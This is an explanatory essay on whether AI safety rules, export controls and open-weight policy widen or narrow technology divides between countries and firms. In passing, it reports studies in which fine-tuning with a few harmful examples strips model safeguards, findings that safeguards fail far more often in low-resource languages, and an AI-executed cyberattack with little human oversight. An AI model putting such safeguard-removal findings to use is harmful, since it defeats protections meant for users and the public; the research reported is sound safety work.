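# Does AI Safety Governance Widen or Narrow Global Technology Divides?

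## What the argument about technology divides says

AI safety governance consists of the laws, company policies and international agreements that aim to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence. A technology divide is a lasting difference between countries or firms in access to AI models, the computing power behind them, or the skills to use them. A rule that makes AI safer can also change who gets to build and use it. Critics call the effect entrenchment when a rule makes it harder for others to catch up with those already ahead.

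In September 2026, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, warned the UN Security Council that efforts to slow the most advanced AI must not become a new form of gatekeeping, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements at that month's General Assembly debate. Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it.

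### Compute, training and safety frameworks

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses the term to cover specialised chips, data centres and the electricity that powers them. The chips are accelerators, which perform many calculations at once. The best known is the graphics processing unit (GPU).

During training, software adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, over billions or trillions of examples. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, is called inference. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the first and largest stage of training as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.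 Companies that train models at or near the highest current level are called frontier developers.

Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations they perform. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, a run of that size would take about 3,200 years on one chip, or about twelve days on a hundred thousand chips running nonstop.

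Lawmakers use these totals to set compute thresholds, the amounts of training compute above which legal duties begin. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found that they all attach duties only to training, not inference. It also points out that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training may need only 10²⁴ if the model does more computation when it is used. A threshold therefore sorts developers only roughly by what their models can do.

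A safety framework is a set of duties that a company, legislature or international body writes to prevent severe harm from AI. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Most of these frameworks remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into law.

Different kinds of safety measures affect different people. Duties on developers require a company that trains a powerful model to test it, document its risks or report accidents. Limits on access determine who may have chips or models. Export controls, for example, are government rules on which foreign countries or persons may receive a technology. The US order of June 2026 on the models of Anthropic, an American frontier developer, is also a limit on access. In a restricted release, the developer chooses which users may have a model. By contrast, anyone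 can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it, and nobody can recall it once it is released.

Finally, international commitments apply to governments. They include the declarations of the AI summits and the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Finland and Norway launched in September 2026. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) summarises it as a call for testing before deployment, independent evaluation, common standards and exploration of a possible international institution. Norway's government says 22 leaders supported it at launch.

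### Firms and countries

Complaints about entrenchment often begin with firms. *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that large AI companies gain from scale, from their data and from customers who find it costly to switch. It cites Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, who charges that these incumbents often write the regulation that binds them. The losers in this account are smaller rivals, many of them in the same country as the incumbents.

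Only 32 countries host data centres specialised for AI, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026), and Africa and Latin America, home to about a quarter of the world's people, together have 3% of its AI compute. About three quarters of the data-centre capacity under construction in September 2025 was in the United States.

An argument about the gap between large and small firms is easily mistaken for one about the gap between countries. *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (LaForge, 2024) says in a single sentence that an approach centred on containing AI would "cement the power" of large rich-world incumbents and hamper young AI companies in developing countries. Both claims may be true, but the first does not establish the second. If California required every developer to pay for an outside audit, a San Francisco start-up would feel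 the cost more than OpenAI would, and the gap between those firms would widen. A company in Nairobi that sells nothing in California would not have to pay, and might even gain a little on the start-up. An export control on AI chips could do the reverse, widening the gap between countries while American start-ups wait less time for chips.

Safety rules in one country can hold back firms in another only if their effects cross the border. LaForge argues that this can happen through imitation, because lawmakers elsewhere often take the EU, China or the United States as their model, and a licensing or reporting regime that suits Brussels or Beijing could stifle start-ups in Nairobi or Brasília. Foreign firms may also have to meet the rules of a large market in order to sell there. Safety duties might also discourage developers from releasing the open-weight models on which companies in poorer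 countries build. All three routes are plausible, but each needs its own evidence, and what a Californian start-up pays for audits is not evidence for any of them.

The phrase "between countries" also covers more than one gap. The United States leads China, and both lead nearly everyone else. *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026) focuses on the other countries, which have little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. A chip control that slows Chinese developers could leave Kenya's position unchanged or worsen it, depending on whom the control covers and where Kenyan firms get their models.

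### The entrenchment argument

Dar gave the Security Council a compact version. If a few set the pace while restrictions hold others back, existing divides will worsen, and a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of "technological exclusion". Spelled out, the argument rests on five premises:

1. The gap in compute, models and skills is large and growing.
2. Safety duties weigh more heavily on those behind than on those ahead.
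3. Limits on access to chips and models hold back those behind more than they hold back the people the limits target.
4. Those behind have little say in the rules.
5. A measure that widens the gap is worse for doing so.

The conclusion is that these effects count against a safety framework, and that governments should redesign frameworks that have them or make up for the harm. A measure that widens the gap could still be worth having if the danger it averts is great enough.

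The first four premises are factual and the fifth is a value judgement. Of the factual premises, the claim that the gap is growing looks the hardest to dispute, but it could refer to the relative gap (the ratio between leader and follower) or the absolute gap (the difference between them). If a leader goes from 100 units of compute to 400 while a follower goes from 10 to 80, the ratio falls from ten to five but the difference rises from 90 to 320. The size of the gap also depends on what is measured. Brookings cites a Microsoft estimate that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used AI tools in late 2025, against 14.1% in the Global South, a far smaller disparity than the one in compute. A growing gap is not by itself evidence that safety rules are the cause, which would require comparing the gap under a given rule with the gap without it.

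The claim about duties depends on fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a smaller budget. A million-dollar audit uses a tenth of a ten-million-dollar budget but a thousandth of a billion-dollar one. A compute threshold can remove this effect by exempting small developers, so whether the claim holds depends on how legislators draft the rule.

The comparison is harder for limits on access. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a writing group at Chinese institutions, objects that export controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading. This objection is hard to reconcile with the entrenchment argument, because a control that does not restrict access cannot hold anyone back. Both claims can be true only if controls fail unevenly, so that a well-funded military programme gets around them but a university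 laboratory in the same country does not.

The evidence is fairly consistent that countries behind in AI have little say in its governance. In the Global Observatory's *When It Comes to Responsible and Safe AI* (2024), Robert Muggah of the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, reported a count of more than 470 sets of AI rules, standards and principles. Europe, the United States and China had produced 63% of them, Latin America and the Caribbean 5%, and African countries 2%. The count treats voluntary codes and binding laws alike, so it is a better measure of where people write documents than of power. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026) also notes that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, and warns of "governance dependency" as well as technological dependency. Okolo and Raji's *The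 Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) similarly describes Western states and corporations shaping frameworks that sideline other countries' priorities. However, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among more than 30 countries and organisations with nominees on the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*, which gives technical feedback and endorses no policy.

In this argument, having little say over the rules explains why a rule that widens a gap in compute might go uncorrected, but it does not itself widen the gap. Having little say is also a grievance in its own right.

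### Why a wider gap would count against a rule

Many governments frame the objection as one of fairness. "The digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide," Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the General Assembly, and Bangladesh's prime minister said much the same. LaForge contrasts misuse of AI with "missed use". Countries with advanced AI industries worry about weapons, disinformation and loss of control, while developing countries worry more about missing out on gains in farming, health and education. A rule that lowers the risk of misuse but increases missed use burdens people who had little part in creating the danger.

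A different argument concerns legitimacy, or who decides the rules. Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados, said that a technology affecting every state "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape", as quoted by Jahangir and Hendrix. The Congolese foreign minister told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had no adequate part in making, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). The United States resists this argument, and its delegate, Michael Kratsios, warned the same meeting that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

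The remaining argument is that technology divides could undermine safety itself, because excluded countries may refuse to cooperate. The World Internet Conference contends that export controls already weaken states' ability and willingness to take part in safety efforts. As a Chinese institution, it has an interest in saying so, since China is the main target of American chip controls, but the reasoning does not depend on its source. If a regulatory gap in one country can become a danger to all, as the same report argues, then safety rules need the consent of governments that gain little from them. Tech Policy Press' *Minding the AI Power Gap* warns more broadly that a widening gap between AI haves and have-nots will fuel populism, migration and conflict.

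These grounds call for different remedies. Money or access could resolve a complaint about fairness without resolving one about legitimacy, and a vote could do the reverse. Of the three, the safety argument depends most on circumstances, because it is weaker wherever a country's refusal would make little difference to the danger.

### Wider access as a safeguard and as a hazard

Governments that are concerned about technology divides disagree about safety rules. Pakistan takes calls to slow frontier AI seriously and Türkiye wants a UN convention, while Nigeria told the General Assembly that it would not surrender its technological future "to paranoia". Experts are split in the same way, and they cite unequal access in support of opposite recommendations.

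In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, links safety in the Global South to inclusion and calls fair access to compute and data essential. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue that the risks are likely to fall hardest on states with the fewest resources to absorb a shock. Wider access is then a safeguard, because a country with its own compute and trained staff can test the systems it depends on. Bengio and colleagues note that current systems perform worse in languages that are scarce in their training data, which testers abroad are badly placed to notice.

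*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) makes the opposite argument, that the danger begins when the gap closes. If present trends continue, the paper predicts that high-performance models will become as common as computers, bringing the risk that individuals gain dangerous capabilities such as bioweapons design. Until then, there may be a "governance window" in which large organisations keep a clear advantage and trusted ones can work out safety procedures. This argument assumes that the leading organisation is safe, which its lead does not guarantee.

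Part of the conflict arises because "access" can mean three things. A clinic that uses a model through a website has access that the developer can monitor and withdraw. Someone who has downloaded the model's parameters can alter it and remove its safeguards. A country with a large stock of accelerators can train its own models. Vaishnaw's case for openness and compute includes the second and third kinds of access, so distinguishing the three narrows the disagreement but does not end it.

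The dispute has produced four views. Critics of current safety rules accept the entrenchment argument that the rules protect the firms and countries already ahead. Others hold that safety and inclusion support each other, because people adopt technology they can trust and governments cooperate more readily on rules they helped to write. Advocates of benefit sharing accept that some restrictions are necessary, but want those who impose them to share the gains with countries without frontier AI, through access, compute, money or training. Defenders of a concentrated lead think a few careful developers well ahead of the rest are safer than many closely matched rivals.

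## The view that safety rules protect those already ahead

Critics accept the entrenchment argument for different reasons. Writers on development worry that some countries could lose the benefits of AI. Open-source advocates object to rules that would make it harder to publish a model. Critics of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them, suspect that leading AI companies ask for regulation because it would hinder their rivals.

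### Missed use

LaForge's contrast between misuse and missed use also appears at greater length in a 2024 policy brief for T20 Brasil, a forum of think tanks that advised the G20 during Brazil's presidency. Like LaForge, the brief concludes that rules based on fear of misuse would favour large incumbents.

The brief supports the argument with an International Monetary Fund estimate that raising internet penetration in sub-Saharan Africa by 10% could add as much as four percentage points to GDP per head. It also cites a late 2023 World Economic Forum survey of more than 60 chief economists, in which some 94% expected AI to raise productivity in high-income countries within five years, but only 53% expected the same in poorer ones.

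These figures suggest that going without a technology causes large losses, but neither involves a safety rule. The 2.7 billion people the brief counts as lacking internet access would miss out on most AI tools whatever safety rules were in place. Missed use is more convincing as a standard for judging rules, under which a government counts the benefits a rule prevents as well as the harms it prevents. The brief accepts that lasting innovation depends on safety and trust, and LaForge asks for missed use and misuse to be given equal weight.

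### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known version of the capture charge in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and held it mainly responsible for state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025). In this account, Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow, which eliminates competition from start-ups and open-source models. Sacks was still repeating the charge in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

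US Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher then at Meta, accused such companies of using questionable studies to win rules that would shut out open-source competitors. He made the accusation after Anthropic reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight.

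People who want more regulation share some of this suspicion. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) calls President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) describes the large AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption as a ruse. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that the big American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial edge.

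The charge often conflates what incumbents intend with what their preferred rules would do. Motive and timing are weak evidence of intent, because a company that sincerely believed its warnings would also repeat them as rival models grew stronger. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), even Sacks said in March 2026 that Anthropic's reasons might be ideological rather than a wish to shut out competitors.

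The leading companies also disagree with one another. In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced an open-weight model nearly as capable as the best American ones, OpenAI joined Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of others in urging Washington not to restrict open models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had ever sought a ban. He did call for mandatory safety testing of all models, open and closed, before release, and for measures to slow China's AI development.

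Whether a safety rule entrenches the companies already ahead does not depend on anyone's motives, though a company's motives do bear on how far legislators should trust its account of the danger. Suppose a government adopted Amodei's testing proposal and applied the same test to everyone. If a fault came to light after release, a company with a closed model could correct it on its own servers, but the developer of an open model could not fix the copies people had already downloaded. Regulators would therefore have reason to demand more of open models before release, and a rule worded identically for everyone could burden their developers more. Governments can draft rules to avoid this. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the White House's August 2026 plan for voluntary review of advanced models would exempt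 lower-cost open ones.

### Costs, access and agendas

The most familiar way rules entrench incumbents is by imposing fixed compliance costs. In Kenya, for example, lawmakers tabled a draft bill that would have required companies to obtain a costly government licence before releasing an AI model. According to T20 Brasil, the idea was popular with American lawmakers, and large American AI companies that would benefit from the barrier had promoted it. Kenyan start-ups protested that the licence would stifle local development. The episode supports LaForge's point that developing countries copy foreign rules, although a single draft bill cannot show how often this happens or how much it costs.

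Limits on access withhold the means of building AI even from developers who can pay for them. In March 2026, Sacks objected to what he described as Anthropic's wish to make companies get Washington's permission before releasing models or selling GPUs anywhere in the world. The US Commerce Department had issued a rule close to part of this in January 2025, requiring a licence to export the weights (trained parameters) of models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to a Brookings essay on open-access AI in Africa, the rule exempted 18 allies, none of them African. African governments might have struggled to qualify for licences, partly because the rule favoured partners whose supply chains did not depend on China, the leading exporter of AI technology to the continent. The department withdrew the rule four months later, so its effect on African developers remained largely hypothetical.

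Another complaint is about which harms governments choose to prevent. In July 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance that safety travels with the technology when countries align how they test AI, measure risk and assign responsibility. Orembo (2026), of Research ICT Africa, replies that this assumes agreement on what safety is, while international work increasingly measures one category of risk and overlooks others. T20 Brasil's examples of harms that get less attention include the abusive working conditions of Kenyans who label training data and São Paulo's use of American facial recognition despite concerns about racial discrimination.

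According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), this imbalance exists partly because others treat the Global South, and it often sees itself, as a market of users rather than an equal partner in creating and governing AI. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) adds that rules made elsewhere press developing countries to adapt their institutions. A skewed agenda could do harm even if it left the gap in compute or models unchanged. For example, a country might assign its few experts to adopting foreign tests for bioweapons risk and have nobody left to examine the cameras its police had bought.

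### Gomes's displacement argument

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, goes further and argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that restricting access can make AI less safe. Gomes starts from the fact that most countries cannot train or host frontier models, so their organisations can either run limited models on ordinary servers or send their data to a foreign provider. Open-weight models partly solve this problem because someone else has already paid for the training and smaller versions run on modest hardware.

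Now suppose governments restrict open-weight models and offer nothing in their place. Gomes expects demand to continue and to move in three directions:

1. Some people turn to informal use, or "shadow AI", running tools that their employer or government has not approved.
2. Others become more dependent on foreign cloud services.
3. Others switch to suppliers outside Western regulation.

Activity therefore shifts from places auditors can partly observe to places where they see very little. The restriction deepens the divide between countries and leaves regulators knowing less about how people use AI.

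Gomes adds that restricting open weights would miss much of the danger. Fine-tuning, which means training a model a little further on chosen examples, can remove safeguards from closed models whose owners let customers fine-tune them, as well as from downloaded models, which are the usual concern. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to compromise the safeguards of one of its closed models, with as few as ten harmful examples and for less than $0.20.

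As evidence of informal use, Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the consultancy Gartner, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. As evidence that people evade controls, he cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The US Department of Justice broke it up in 2025. Gomes also notes that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free software lets people run compressed versions on consumer hardware, outside any monitored cloud.

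This evidence shows that people get around restrictions, but it is weaker evidence on whether restrictions backfire. Gartner asked about workplace bans on public tools, not a government ban on open weights, and its figure does not show how much more employees would have used the tools without a ban. Chip controls may have kept out many more chips than the $160 million worth that were smuggled. Hugging Face grew while open models were legal, so its growth suggests that a ban would be difficult to enforce but does not show where users would go.

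The predicted effects also conflict, because some of them reduce sovereignty but arguably improve safety. A hospital that replaces a downloaded model with an American cloud service loses independence, but the provider can monitor its use and cut it off. Of the predicted effects, only informal use and the move to other suppliers support the claim that restriction makes AI less safe. The fine-tuning result is similarly limited as evidence, because OpenAI can screen what customers submit and close their accounts, which nobody can do with a downloaded file.

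Gomes concedes that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and claims only that displacement may offset the gain where no governed alternative exists. Subsidised, monitored cloud access could be one such alternative, and Gomes expects it to keep more users within reach of auditors. He would prefer to let models circulate and build the checks into the chips, which would keep signed records of large training runs. An international body modelled loosely on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would oversee the system. Because Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC dominate the chip supply, Gomes wants regional bodies such as the African Union to do the verification. Otherwise, developing countries could use the system but would have no role in governing it.

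### Open-weight models as the remedy

Many critics of safety rules oppose restrictions on open-weight models. In July 2026 a group of technology companies and investors argued in Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) that these models let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on an advanced model without training their own, and keep control of their data without depending on a single supplier. The letter is about American competitiveness, and many of its signatories have a commercial interest in open models, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them. But the argument about training costs is stronger in countries where nobody can afford to train a frontier model.

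How much open models narrow the divide depends partly on how far they trail the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score on a common index of capabilities. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. It scored 337, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

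Earlier releases show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lag could be longer. The lag also varies by skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer one in cybersecurity, using an index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI.

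A constant lag can still mean a substantial difference in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of task they can complete, measured in human working time. It estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, and that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. The best closed model can therefore handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open one. If the doubling time for closed models were three months, the same lag would make those tasks about 2.8 times as long. On Mozilla's figures, open models were improving faster than closed ones, doubling every 3.9 months.

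The Atlantic Council reports that Chinese laboratories have released the strongest open models since 2025. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models with the most traffic in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, had open weights. Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. The leading American open model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the best closed models, almost twice as far behind as Kimi.

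Governments already use open models to build their own. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, tracks 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of them are language models, and according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, the developers of 40 of those disclose how they are building them. Nineteen start from an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and four do both. CNAS (2026) finds that countries increasingly regard open weights as the most practical way to avoid dependence on one supplier. These figures include rich countries, so they do not measure adoption in the developing world alone.

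Evidence from individual regions is patchy. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes how the developers of Southeast Asia's main regional models have combined American and Chinese base models to avoid relying on either country. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease by pointing a phone at a leaf, using a model small enough to run on the phone without a signal. For a use like that, being three months or even three years behind the frontier may hardly matter.

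Sharma doubts that downloading a model makes a country independent. The file is free and permanent, but the chips, cloud services and trained engineers needed to run it cost money and may come from the same supplier. The "sovereign" AI system that Malaysia announced in 2025 consisted of a DeepSeek model running on Huawei chips, and the government retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Users also depend on the next release, because a downloaded model soon falls behind. Sharma considers the dependence shallow for now, since a ministry could still switch to an American model within months.

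Beijing may also choose to share less. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reported in August that Chinese policy was converging on free release for basic models, security review for frontier models and domestic use only for the most sensitive. A remedy that relies on Chinese releases could therefore weaken, and the countries using the models would have no say in the decision.

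### The cost of hosting a large open model

A downloaded model still needs hardware to run it. An accelerator reads the model's parameters constantly during use, so they normally sit in its own fast memory. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 GB. One large server with eight 141 GB accelerators provides 1,128 GB, which leaves 128 GB for users' text and the model's intermediate results. Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, would leave only 28 GB. Storing each parameter in half a byte would shrink the trillion-parameter model to 500 GB, which four accelerators could hold, usually with some loss of quality.

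Prices vary with the supplier and the cost of memory, but $400,000 is a reasonable round figure for such a server. That would be a fifth of the yearly computing budget of a university that spent $2 million, and 0.8% of the budget of a ministry with $50 million a year. Brookings cites a study of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform for machine-learning competitions, in which only 1% had GPUs on their own premises. Another 4% paid for GPUs in the cloud, and most of those could afford no more than about $1,000 a month, which would take about 33 years to add up to the price of the server.

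The purchase price is therefore a much greater obstacle to individuals and small laboratories than to governments, which could buy a server and share it among many users. Governments would also need engineers to maintain it and a reliable power supply, and Brookings reports that countries in sub-Saharan Africa average 87 blackouts a year. In Mozilla's developer survey, infrastructure and compute costs were the most common obstacle to using open models. In both South Asia and South America, about 28% of respondents named them, only slightly more than the 26% in North America. The survey has no separate figure for Africa and could not include people whom the cost had kept out of the field.

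Smaller models cost less but are also less capable. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top of the capability index it uses, and the best that fits on a single GPU scores 23 points below. The leading open model trailed the closed leader by only three points, so at least seven of the ten points reflect the limits of a single server. Someone with only one server or one GPU therefore lags by more than Raschka's 93 days.

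Users can rent access to an open model from a hosting company instead of buying hardware. This is cheaper for occasional use, but if the host is abroad, it brings back the dependence on foreign clouds that Gomes describes. Local hosts may face licence restrictions. According to Sharma, the Kimi K3 licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot.

### The objection that nobody can recall the weights

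The main objection to this remedy is that open release is irreversible. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The Centre for Future Generations adds that users can strip out the safeguards with minimal effort. The UK AI Security Institute, whose findings Gomes cites, has done so in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Nvidia's letter acknowledges the loss of control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

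Supporters of open models reply that prohibiting them would be worse. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength to find and fix weaknesses. They add that relying on a handful of closed systems would create single points of failure, which could break down or be hacked without outsiders noticing. The argument about defenders is most persuasive in cybersecurity, where a defender with a capable model can find a flaw and distribute a patch. It is less persuasive for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes far longer to produce and deliver than a software update.

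Another reply is that a single government cannot prevent the spread of open-weight models. Just Security argues that restricting models is unlikely to succeed when developers on every continent release and adapt them. If Washington stopped American companies from publishing weights, developers elsewhere could still download Chinese ones. Washington has so far acted cautiously. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its main export blacklist and had turned to measures such as limits on government purchasing.

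The futility argument concerns what one country can achieve alone, and does not show that any particular release is safe. It would be much weaker if China also began to withhold its strongest models, because the two countries could then delay the spread of the most dangerous capabilities for longer. Developing countries would lose the most from this, because they have few other ways to get a near-frontier model that they can run themselves.

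*Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 paper on open-weight policy, takes an intermediate position. It recommends tiered release, with openness varying by model, alongside investment in technical safeguards and preparation for misuse. Such a policy could leave crop diagnosis and translation models freely available while delaying the release of a model that could help someone design a pathogen. It is harder to apply to general-purpose models, because the same model may be able to do all three.

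## The view that safety and inclusion support each other

Wiaterek and colleagues argue that developing countries will gain more from AI if they invest early in testing it, securing it and regulating it predictably. They reject the view, common among critics of safety rules, that a country can have more safety or more access only by accepting less of the other. Okolo and Raji add the political argument that rules written without most countries' participation often do not fit those countries. Podar, Baffour and colleagues make a similar case in *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, written for the youth advocacy group Encode, and ask richer governments to help set up safety institutes in the Global South.

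Whether safety supports inclusion depends largely on what counts as safety. Wiaterek and colleagues use the word for everything from preventing catastrophic misuse to preventing bias and job losses. That definition covers both a Kenyan bank checking its chatbot's answers in Kiswahili, which helps Kenyans use AI, and a government refusing to export model weights, which may keep AI from them. The arguments that safety and inclusion support each other mostly concern measures like the bank's, so they could all be correct without answering the critics' complaint about licences and export controls.

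### Shocks that poor states cannot absorb

Wiaterek and colleagues illustrate the danger with a 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica. It hit more than 20 government agencies, led the president to declare a national emergency and cost about 2.4% of a year's GDP. They also say that cybercrime cost African nations 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, in 2021, but these two figures cannot both be right, because $4.12 billion was about 0.15% of Africa's combined GDP of about $2.7 trillion.

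The attack on Costa Rica shows how much harm a digital failure can do to a small state, but the attackers did not need AI, so the argument depends on AI making such attacks more common or more severe. India's government evidently takes that possibility seriously. In July 2026 its IT secretary said it was seeking access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws. American export restrictions were a hurdle. Meanwhile, the national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, was testing with substitutes that offered 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities, according to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) reported that CERT-In later obtained limited access and began controlled tests in an isolated environment.

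The Indian case complicates the claim that safety and inclusion go together. Spending on cyber defence makes India safer and better able to use AI, but the restrictions that kept Mythos from attackers also kept it from Indian defenders for months. The argument from shocks therefore gives poor states a good reason to build defences but a much weaker reason to welcome limits on access.

### Trust and adoption

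Another argument is that people will not use technology they distrust. Wiaterek and colleagues point to M-PESA, Kenya's mobile-money service, whose security and institutional backing reassured its first users. Podar and colleagues cite research finding that M-PESA lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of Kenya's total, out of poverty.

M-PESA is weak evidence that safety measures drive adoption, because it also met an urgent need to send money in a country with few bank branches. Podar and colleagues note that it exposed people to new kinds of fraud and to opaque pricing, yet Kenyans kept using it. Wiaterek and colleagues also say that public trust in AI is already high in developing countries. If so, distrust can hardly be holding back adoption there, and the cost of devices and data is a more likely cause. Partnership on AI's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (2026) describes levels of trust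 as more varied.

High trust supports a different argument for testing, which is that it protects people who already use AI, whether or not it persuades others to adopt it. A farmer who believes whatever a chatbot recommends about pesticides will suffer more from a bad answer than a sceptical neighbour would. How much protection users need depends partly on the language they speak.

### Model safety across languages

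Developers train and test safeguards largely in English, and the concern is greatest for low-resource languages, which are scarce in training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the early evidence. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that a widely deployed model's safeguards failed on up to 79% of unsafe requests in low-resource languages, compared with less than 1% in English. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when the user meant no harm.

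More recent tests find smaller gaps. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) put 75 prompts in each of six languages to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024. The model gave no unsafe answers in English but 35 in 375 (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, with rates from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 800 trials. However, with only 75 English prompts, the true English rate could be as high as about 4%. Software did the translation and grading, and no native speakers checked the grades.

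*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test by government bodies from eight countries and the European Union. Singapore's safety institute ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full set had 699 prompts per language, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override safeguards. On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Every language came within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result.

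The results for individual languages and risks are less consistent than the averages. In tests of attempts to override safeguards, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Kiswahili, and the same was true in Japanese and Korean, the languages of two rich countries. Privacy results were worse in English than in several other languages. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points, so a Kenyan ministry's choice of model could matter more than the language it used. Vij and colleagues treat the results as indicative because most languages had a single run and few annotators.

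AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, did worse in every language. In a July 2025 joint test, the pass rate in English was about 40%, only marginally better than in the other languages, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The highest rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. The main problem was poor safety in every language, so a Kiswahili speaker would have gained little by switching to English.

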